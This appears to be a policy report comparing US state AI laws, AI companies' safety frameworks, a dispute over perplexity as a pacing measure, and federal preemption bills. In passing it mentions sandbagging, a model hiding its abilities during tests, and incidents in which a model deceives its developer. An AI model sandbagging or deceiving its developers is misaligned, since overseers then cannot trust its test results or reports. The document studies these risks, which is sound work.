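Few state AI rules match one another as closely as the frontier AI laws do. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. Four types of rules had very different outcomes. Colorado repealed its broad law on high-risk AI before it took effect. States passed fourteen chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, which share core provisions but set very different penalties. Several states copied a "right to compute" bill, but only Montana had passed the full version a year later. Insurance regulators in 24 states adopted the same bulletin, apparently with few changes, without needing a vote in the legislature.

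### Colorado repeals its own template

Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems, which help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It put duties on the developers of these systems and on "deployers", the businesses that use them. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait.

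Colorado's AI act came out of an effort to write similar laws in many states. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led a working group of legislators from dozens of states, including Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado act. They compared ideas and drafts with help from the Future of Privacy Forum. The Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia bills shared much of their vocabulary, but only Colorado's became law. Connecticut's broad bill failed in two sessions, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill there in 2025.

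Both states then passed much narrower bills. Connecticut's 2026 law, SB 5, has rules on chatbots and young people's safety, and a program that lets companies test AI products under relaxed requirements. Virginia's HB 797 only requires a state commission to study whether independent organizations could assess AI systems. New York's Senate, by contrast, passed a Colorado-style bill that would add independent audits. Engine says the Senate sent the bill to the Assembly in June.

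Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 act, and soon set up a group to propose changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators postponed the start date to June 30, 2026. Then the AI company xAI sued to block the act, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which Rodriguez also sponsored and which takes effect in January 2027.

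The replacement dropped several of the original duties:

- the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes as an affirmative duty;
- risk management programs;
- impact assessments, in which a business examines what its system could do to people;
- notices to the attorney general about high-risk systems.

Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds bias audits to the list, along with a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

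Under SB 189, a business must tell people when it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the tool's role. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the business must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and can't simply defer to the software. The tool's developer must give the business technical documentation, and both must keep records for three years.

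Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a business normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that residents can't sue and that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools.

Colorado mostly cut the duties that were hardest to check and kept easier ones. A rejected job applicant can notice that no explanation arrived, but people outside a company can't see that it lacks a risk program. If wording spread without changing conduct, the duties hardest to check should have survived. Legislators seem instead to have cut the duties that cost businesses the most, including some that a company could have met with paperwork.

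### Chatbot laws with a common core

Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills introduced in 34 states in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, puts the number at more than 100, of which 14 had become law by July. In each of the 14 states that enacted one, a single party controlled the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Republicans controlled eight of these states and Democrats six.

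Most of these laws build on laws California and New York passed in 2025. They require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and they require operators to address certain risks, including self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Their other requirements differ greatly, as three of the laws show. The entries follow Engine's descriptions, except for Washington's right to sue.

| | Washington (HB 2225) | Oregon (SB 1546) | Tennessee (SB 1493) |
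|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Companion chatbots, which must identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm | Chatbots, with a focus on protecting minors | Knowingly training AI to do certain things, including simulating human conversation or giving emotional support |
| Right to sue | Apparently through the state's general consumer protection law | Yes | Yes, with $150,000 in damages |
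| Criminal penalty | None reported | None reported | Class A felony |
| Other remedies | None reported | None reported | A court can order the company to shut down or retrain the model |

The Tennessee entry may overstate the law. Taken literally, it means that almost anyone who knowingly trained a chatbot would be guilty of a felony, and Engine has an interest in making the law sound alarming. The felony may be much narrower under the statute's exact wording. The same legislature passed another bill that only orders a study of how to regulate chatbots. Engine also calls Oregon's law the first chatbot law with a right to sue, but California's 2025 law already had one.

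Other states changed what the bills covered. Georgia's law includes chatbots built into other products, which earlier proposals did not cover. In 2025, Maine only required businesses to disclose when a customer was talking to AI, but the next year it banned therapy chatbots. The parties also disagree on how to protect children. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

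No national group had written a model bill that most of these legislatures could start from. ALEC approved one on AI and mental health at its 2026 annual meeting, after most legislatures had finished for the year. It would require disclosure, set a standard for liability, and give legal protection to developers that follow certain practices. If conservative legislators take it up in 2027, the next group of laws may be more alike than the first.

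### The right to compute

"Right to compute" bills regulate governments instead of companies. Their supporters want any restriction on owning or using computers, software or AI to pass the strictest test courts apply, the one they use for limits on free speech. *Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, uses Colorado's 2024 act as an example of what a right to compute law should guard against.

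Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes the model ALEC then offered as "essentially identical". Most of the wording is, but ALEC left out the main duty in Montana's act. The table compares ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* with the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the committee version of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) as introduced.

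| Clause | Montana (enacted) | ALEC's model | Ohio HB 392 | New Hampshire HB 1124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a restriction | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Same | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Same as Montana |
| Who must meet it | State and local government | Same | State agencies and local governments, but not the legislature | Same as Montana |
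| Rights it invokes | Property and free expression | Same, with a blank for the state's constitution | None | Property, free expression and privacy |
| Risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Required after the system is in use | Not required | Required before or soon after the system is in use | Not required |
| How far the policy must follow NIST or another framework | Must "consider" it | No rule | Must conform to it | No rule |

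ALEC's model still lists "ensuring" that AI-controlled facilities develop a risk policy as an example of a compelling government interest. A state that copies the model could therefore require such a policy later, but the model itself doesn't require one, and neither does New Hampshire's bill.

Montana's duty is weak because it has no firm deadline or penalty. As introduced, the bill would also have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control of a facility and return control to people within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes how legislators removed that requirement. Shutdown requirements have now disappeared from both this bill, which was meant to protect computing, and California's attempt to regulate AI.

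Mistakes show where some of the text came from. Montana's act cites an AI standard as "ISO/IEC 4200" instead of ISO/IEC 42001, and Ohio's bill repeats the error. Montana's definitions seem to come from the kind of bill that the right to compute is supposed to stop. Much like Colorado's 2024 act, they use the terms "deployer" and "consequential decision" and exempt a long list of ordinary tools, from calculators to spam filters. But Montana's act never defines "consequential decision", so it is unclear which systems need a risk policy.

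Ohio's drafters made changes to the text they copied. They require a risk policy to conform to a recognized framework, and they let governments regulate how their own employees use AI. They also loosened the definition of a compelling interest. Montana requires an interest that the government can't achieve "through less restrictive means", while Ohio requires only one that the government can't achieve without some burden on computing. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, urged Ohio's legislators to move closer to Montana's definition, but the committee's version still uses Ohio's own.

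Leaving out the legislature also makes the wording of Ohio's bill a more accurate description of what it can do. An ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from passing a contrary one, so even Montana's broader wording mainly restrains state agencies, cities and counties. The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes such limits on local power, was tracking five right-to-compute proposals in April 2026 and reported in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) that most were based on ALEC's model.

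None of the five had passed. New Hampshire's House approved HB 1124 after a unanimous committee vote, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), a bill tracker, shows 96 submissions against it and 11 in favor, though these count only people who chose to write in and don't measure public opinion as a whole. New Hampshire's other proposal, a constitutional amendment, had already died in the House. A Virginia committee postponed that state's bill, which added limits on liability and a ban on local regulation. South Carolina's bill was still in its first committee in March, and Ohio's had left committee by August but hadn't received a vote of the full House.

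Arizona passed a much narrower law in 2025. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342* only stops cities and counties from regulating the use of computing power in a home. In 2026, the legislature passed a bill to limit state agencies' rules on AI and computing, but the governor vetoed it as redundant (Arizona Senate, 2026).

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Regulators from 15 states worked through three drafts of it, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. A bulletin explains how a regulator interprets existing law and what the regulator expects of companies. In this one, regulators tell insurers to have a written AI program that covers governance, risk management, outside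 vendors and notice to consumers.

By May 2026, 24 states and Washington, DC had adopted it, according to NAIC (2026). A professional association can produce an early rush of adoptions. In this case, 21 of the 25 jurisdictions adopted it in 2024, three more did so by March 2025, and only Hawaii has joined them since.

Adopters of the NAIC model bulletin appear to have changed it very little. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) reports "little to no material changes" among those that had adopted it by that March, and names no exceptions. NAIC warns that its list of adopters does not show whether each state kept every element, so a clause-by-clause comparison could find edits that matter.

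Four states have their own rules instead. Texas (2020), California (2022) and Colorado (November 2023) acted before the template existed, so their rules weren't a rejection of it. Only New York wrote its rules afterwards. Colorado's rules for life insurers are more prescriptive than the template, according to InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024).

The bulletin's effect on insurers' conduct is less clear. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement by spring 2025. Some legislatures have since passed firmer rules. Brennen reports that at least six new laws in 2026 restricted health insurers' use of AI, including ones in Iowa and Washington, which had both adopted the bulletin two years earlier.

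### Which explanation fits?

With five explanations and only four families, no comparison can prove which one is right. It can show where each one fails.

| | High-risk AI | Chatbots | Right to compute | Insurance bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Businesses in many industries | Chatbot companies | Mostly governments | Insurers |
| Organized sponsor | Legislators' working group | None nationally at first | ALEC and state think tanks | NAIC |
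| Party | Mainly Democratic | Both | Mainly Republican | Both |
| Public alarm | Diffuse | High, especially about children | Low | Low |
| Professional body that adopters share | No | No | No | Yes |
| Result | One law, later replaced | Many laws that vary | One full law and several similar bills | 25 adoptions with few known changes |

The number of regulated firms helps explain Colorado's retreat. The frontier AI laws bind a handful of companies, whereas Colorado's act reached employers, lenders, hospitals and schools, many of which had their own regulators and reasons to want an exemption. SB 189 generally treats insurers that follow Colorado's insurance rules as compliant, and it exempts most healthcare businesses covered by federal privacy law. But the number of firms can't be the whole explanation, because the insurance bulletin spread even though there are far more insurers than frontier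 developers. It probably helped that insurers already answered to a single regulator in each state.

Organized sponsors seem better at spreading a bill's wording than at getting it passed. ALEC, ALEC's lobbying arm, and think tanks in Montana, Ohio and South Carolina backed the right to compute. The resulting bills were similar enough to share a typing error, but they produced only one full law. Fourteen chatbot bills passed without a comparable sponsor.

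Party predicts who introduces a bill better than what happens to it. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control now strongly predicts which policies a state adopts, and Republicans sponsored the right-to-compute bills. Yet New Hampshire's version stalled in a Republican-majority Senate. Democrats led both Colorado's original law and its replacement, which passed with broad bipartisan support. Among chatbot laws, party affected the age-check clauses but not whether states acted.

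Public alarm is the best explanation for the number of chatbot laws, though nobody has measured its effect separately from other causes. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws may also have steered legislators toward chatbots, because it spared laws on child safety. But alarm doesn't make laws alike, because a legislature that wants to act quickly on a frightening story may pick whichever remedy seems strongest, and Oregon and Tennessee picked different ones.

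A shared professional body best explains why versions of a policy stay alike. DiMaggio and Powell expected professional norms to have this effect, and insurance commissioners are a clear example. They helped write the bulletin, voted on it as a group, and could then issue it themselves. The legislators in Maroney's group could also agree on a draft, but each then had to persuade a legislative majority and a governor in their own state.

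Comparisons within states support this better than the table does. Connecticut and Virginia both issued the insurance bulletin in 2024, around the time their broad AI bills were failing. Each state's voters, budget and concerns about biased software were much the same for both texts, so the different outcomes must be due mainly to what the texts required and who had to approve them. In October 2025, Colorado amended its rules on how insurers govern their algorithms and manage the risks. Seven months later, it kept those rules but repealed similar duties for everyone else.

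These comparisons can't show whether the bulletin stayed so similar across states because a professional body wrote it or because of its other advantages. It needed no vote, it largely explained laws that insurers already had to follow, and regulators have hardly enforced it. NAIC also writes model laws, which need a legislature's approval. If it wrote one on AI with the same content, researchers could see how much the similarity depended on avoiding a vote by checking how many states that issued the bulletin rejected or rewrote the law.

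## Are AI companies' safety frameworks becoming alike?

AI companies' safety frameworks share an outline, but their promises differ a lot. Most companies list the same few dangers, test their models for them, and plan stronger safeguards for models that come close to posing them. When researchers scored twelve frameworks clause by clause, the best got 34% and the worst 8%. Companies had mostly not copied their rivals' strongest clauses. Anthropic, which published the first framework, has since made its best-known promise depend on what other companies do.

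### How one policy became twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. A year after publishing its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to give other companies an example to draw on.

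At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison of the frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The pledge carried no penalty, so a company lost little by ignoring it. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, so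 any new one is weaker evidence of imitation than the first twelve were.

A company that wants a template can start from one of METR's two example drafts. One is for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. Unlike school board associations, which recommend their samples, METR calls its drafts "illustrative only" and says they are not recommendations.

### The same parts with different contents

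A typical framework is a chain of if-then rules:

1. The company picks threat areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. For each area, it sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection.
3. It tests its models to see whether they are near the threshold.
4. If one is, the company adds safeguards, which limit what users can do with the model and protect its weights from theft.
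5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or stops developing the model.
6. Governance rules set out who approves these decisions and who checks the work.

METR found limits on use and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, and protection of model weights in eleven. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. According to METR, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA promised safeguards without setting a capability threshold that would trigger them.

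In such tallies, a vague clause counts as much as a firm one, so the table compares what three leading companies wrote. The Anthropic column comes from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other two columns cover version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, using quotations and ratings from METR and from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI.

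| Part | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (as of December 2025) | Google DeepMind (as of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat areas | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI |
| Lower threshold for weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Meaningfully helps novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Adds severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI |
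| Tests | Results go into a public risk report every three to six months | Results go to an internal safety advisory group | The company also weighs evidence beyond the model, such as its own progress in speeding up research |
| Safeguards | At least as strong as its current ones, which include filters for dangerous requests | Required before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Security levels matched to thresholds, and a list of limits on use that it "may include" |
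| Pausing | Required only in certain competitive situations | Halts development at "Critical" | Has conditions, which SaferAI rated at 25% or less |
| Governance | A named officer, with a trust outside the board that can demand outside reviews | A board committee that can reverse decisions | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons are worded differently but may impose nearly the same duty. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, when few people had generative AI, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

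The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are further apart. A model would cross one of OpenAI's by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Anthropic's threshold applies if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. (It also applies if models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.) Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, training becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the rate, it would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Even so, if the two companies had equally capable models, Anthropic could reach its threshold well before OpenAI reached this one.

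Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the other two companies' policies do. According to METR, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered threats from cyber operations.

### What the scores show about copying

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for a complete, detailed commitment. Firm wording scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

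The researchers then assembled an imaginary framework from the highest score any company got on each criterion, and it scored 54%. For example, Anthropic got 75% for having an executive in charge of risk and 0% for a management risk committee, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got 25% and 90%. If these were the only criteria and they counted equally, Anthropic would score 37.5% and G42 would score 57.5%. A company that copied the better clause from each would score 82.5%.

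If all twelve companies had copied one template faithfully, the median would be close to the 54%. The 36-point gap suggests that they copied the outline but not one another's strongest clauses. Some gap would appear anyway, because the highest of twelve scores will sometimes be generous. But generous scoring can't explain why G42 got 90% for its risk committee when nearly every other company got zero.

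The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. In risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. This counts against the idea that companies leave out strong clauses mainly because the science is immature. Nobody can copy a reliable test that hasn't been invented, but any company can copy G42's committee. Lack of staff is not a good explanation either, because Google DeepMind scored 20% and G42 scored 24%. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as it disclosed, so that score may partly reflect a shared idea of what a good framework contains.)

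Safety frameworks can each include a clause on halting and still commit companies to little. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release, but xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short.

Stelling and colleagues rated only the frameworks, so a careful company could score low if it does more than it writes down. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good.

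### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and publishes a log of the changes. These are some of the most important, with the company's reasons:

| Version | Clause | What happened to it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every three months | Weakened to every six | Teams were rushing the tests |
| 2.0 | A sixfold margin between tested models and danger | Replaced with informal estimates | The science couldn't support a precise figure |
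| 2.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Added | Progress could outpace safety testing |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dropped | It added needless complexity |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Dropped from the security standard then planned for more dangerous models | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk was small |
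| 3.0 (February 2026) | A promise to pause if safeguards fall short | Weakened, and made to depend on rivals | Pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front |
| 3.0 | Regular public risk reports | Added | More transparency and accountability |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Outside review of the risk reports | Strengthened: the company's oversight trust can demand one | None in the log |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Access to unredacted reports for all staff with regular clearance | Weakened to at least 200 employees | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company |

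In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and in the same update it doubled the testing interval. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its explanation for the longer interval is plausible, but when a company rewrites a rule after failing to meet it, the rule becomes a weaker constraint next time.

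Naver, a South Korean company, may still follow a version of Anthropic's old testing schedule. It tests its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic's first policy contained the same two numbers. If Naver borrowed them, its written schedule is now stricter than Anthropic's. A city can similarly end up with an older version of the ACLU's surveillance ordinance.

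The promise to pause was the most important one in the early versions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI (a research center separate from the GovAI Coalition of public agencies), explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

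Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company stops while others continue, that company loses its ability to do safety research on leading models, and the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

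The old promise was less absolute than it sounded, because version 2.2 let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had already created the same danger. The weaker promise that replaced it came with duties that outsiders can check more easily, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. California's legislators made a similar trade-off when they moved from SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, to SB 53, which requires disclosure.

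Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and says it uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in that policy.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's first framework tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its other rules. Google DeepMind's framework diverged from OpenAI's five months later, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have become more alike on weapons, since both once had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon and now have them only for chemical and biological weapons.

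OpenAI also rewrote its rule on releases. Under the first version, it could not release a model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards. Version 2 has no medium level, and OpenAI can release a model at the "High" level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules depend on the company's own judgment, but the old one produced a rating that outsiders could compare with the limit. Version 2 also added subjects for study, including sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests.

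A draft of xAI's safety framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, Stelling and colleagues report. Because of the removal, xAI never had to apply those thresholds to a model that had passed them, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

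These cases better fit the view that adopters rewrite the templates they receive than the view that templates make adopters alike. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Outsiders can at least judge Anthropic's reasons from its log.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies tie their safeguards to what their competitors do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's each let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The argument is that one more such model adds little risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's top threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a rival's might not count.

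Anthropic's current policy also has clauses that could push safeguards up:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead** with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- **If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards,** Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own work if necessary.
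- **If any competitor adopts a much better safeguard** at a cost that Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A clause like the last one is an instruction to copy, which is rare in the policies that researchers have studied. But matching clauses make companies alike without determining how safe they are. If two companies each promise strong safeguards as long as the other has them, both keep their promise whether both have strong safeguards or neither does.

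The condition about every competitor is especially hard to meet, because one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its policy does make the excuse harder to use. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the oversight trust must approve the risk report, which must explain how the comparison affected the decision.

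### The dispute over a common measure

Companies can apply such clauses only if they know how advanced their rivals' models are. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure on November 22, 2026. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

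Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 1/0.5 = 2, and a perfect predictor would have one of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called the loss, which is 0.69 for the first model and 0 for the second. OpenAI published its own figures for the first time, and they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models.

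In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI has reached its threshold for AI that speeds up research, because the threshold concerns a model's overall improvement. The estimate also rests on few models, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the set of test data is small.

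OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the broader idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, praised OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to using loss alone to set a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan also pointed out that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

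OpenAI's models support the objection about training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5 had a lower one. A limit just below GPT-4's level would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the later, more capable GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers hard to do safely.

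Companies might also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is highly capable but never uses the letter Z. It would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, so it would score as the worst model in the world. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company breaks text into pieces in its own way.

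Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think such a party could easily create a shared test set. Like Kaplan, they worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods during the limit. Companies could then race ahead when it was lifted.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest, since both want shared measures and both have now published data that AI companies rarely release. A common measure of capability would help Anthropic judge whether it is in the lead. But Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards depends on whether those safeguards are strong, which a capability measure would not show.

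### What would show convergence in practice?

To find out whether companies are acting alike, an outside evaluator could run the same tests on several companies' models. When two models got similar results, the evaluator would compare which requests each company then blocked, how it protected the weights, who it let use the model and whether it delayed the release. If practices were converging, these responses would become more alike over the years, even if the companies' thresholds were worded differently.

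Researchers would learn the most from cases where following a framework is expensive for the company. If a company delays a finished model after a rival has released a similar one, for example, its framework has affected its conduct. Researchers would learn little from a company adding a safeguard it was already planning. They could also study what happens after one company introduces a better safeguard. If Anthropic follows its clause on catching up, it should adopt a comparable safeguard or explain why the cost would be higher for it.

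All of this requires access that companies have been slow to promise. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's newer policy does let outside reviewers publish their concerns, as long as they protect confidential information. But it requires such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the public report on a model that could automate AI research leaves out important information. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its procedures, but this doesn't cover whether the procedures worked.

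Without special access, outsiders can check whether a company that commits to sharing its test results publishes them when it releases a model. xAI made that commitment in its framework and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

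## Could federal law, European rules or audits impose uniformity?

A single federal law could give every state the same frontier AI rules, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Europe already has a detailed code for company safety frameworks, and the US government tests several companies' models before release. Both could make companies act more alike even if their published promises differ. However, fining companies for breaking their own frameworks could give them a reason to promise less.

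### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a floor, which applies everywhere but lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules. One federal draft from June 2026 would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York allows 72 hours. The draft set a ceiling, so companies would have had 15 days everywhere. If it had set a floor, New York could have kept its shorter deadline.

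Congress has also considered blocking state rules without replacing them. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Its backers later cut the period to five years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. They turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. In September, Reuters reported that senators were drafting their own bill. The Senate column below comes from Stan (2026), *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.

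| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | "New substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports | State AI laws, to an unknown extent |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Unknown |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months for large developers | A yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones | Negotiators disagree about who should run the tests |
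| Power to stop a release | None reported | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
| Last known stage | Discussion draft | Introduced in the House | No published text |

The June draft borrowed heavily from state laws. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), some of its transparency provisions matched California's almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum identified several departures from the state definitions. The draft set a minimum revenue even for the basic category of "frontier developer", didn't require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reverses all three, so the federal text moved closer to the state laws as its sponsors revised it.

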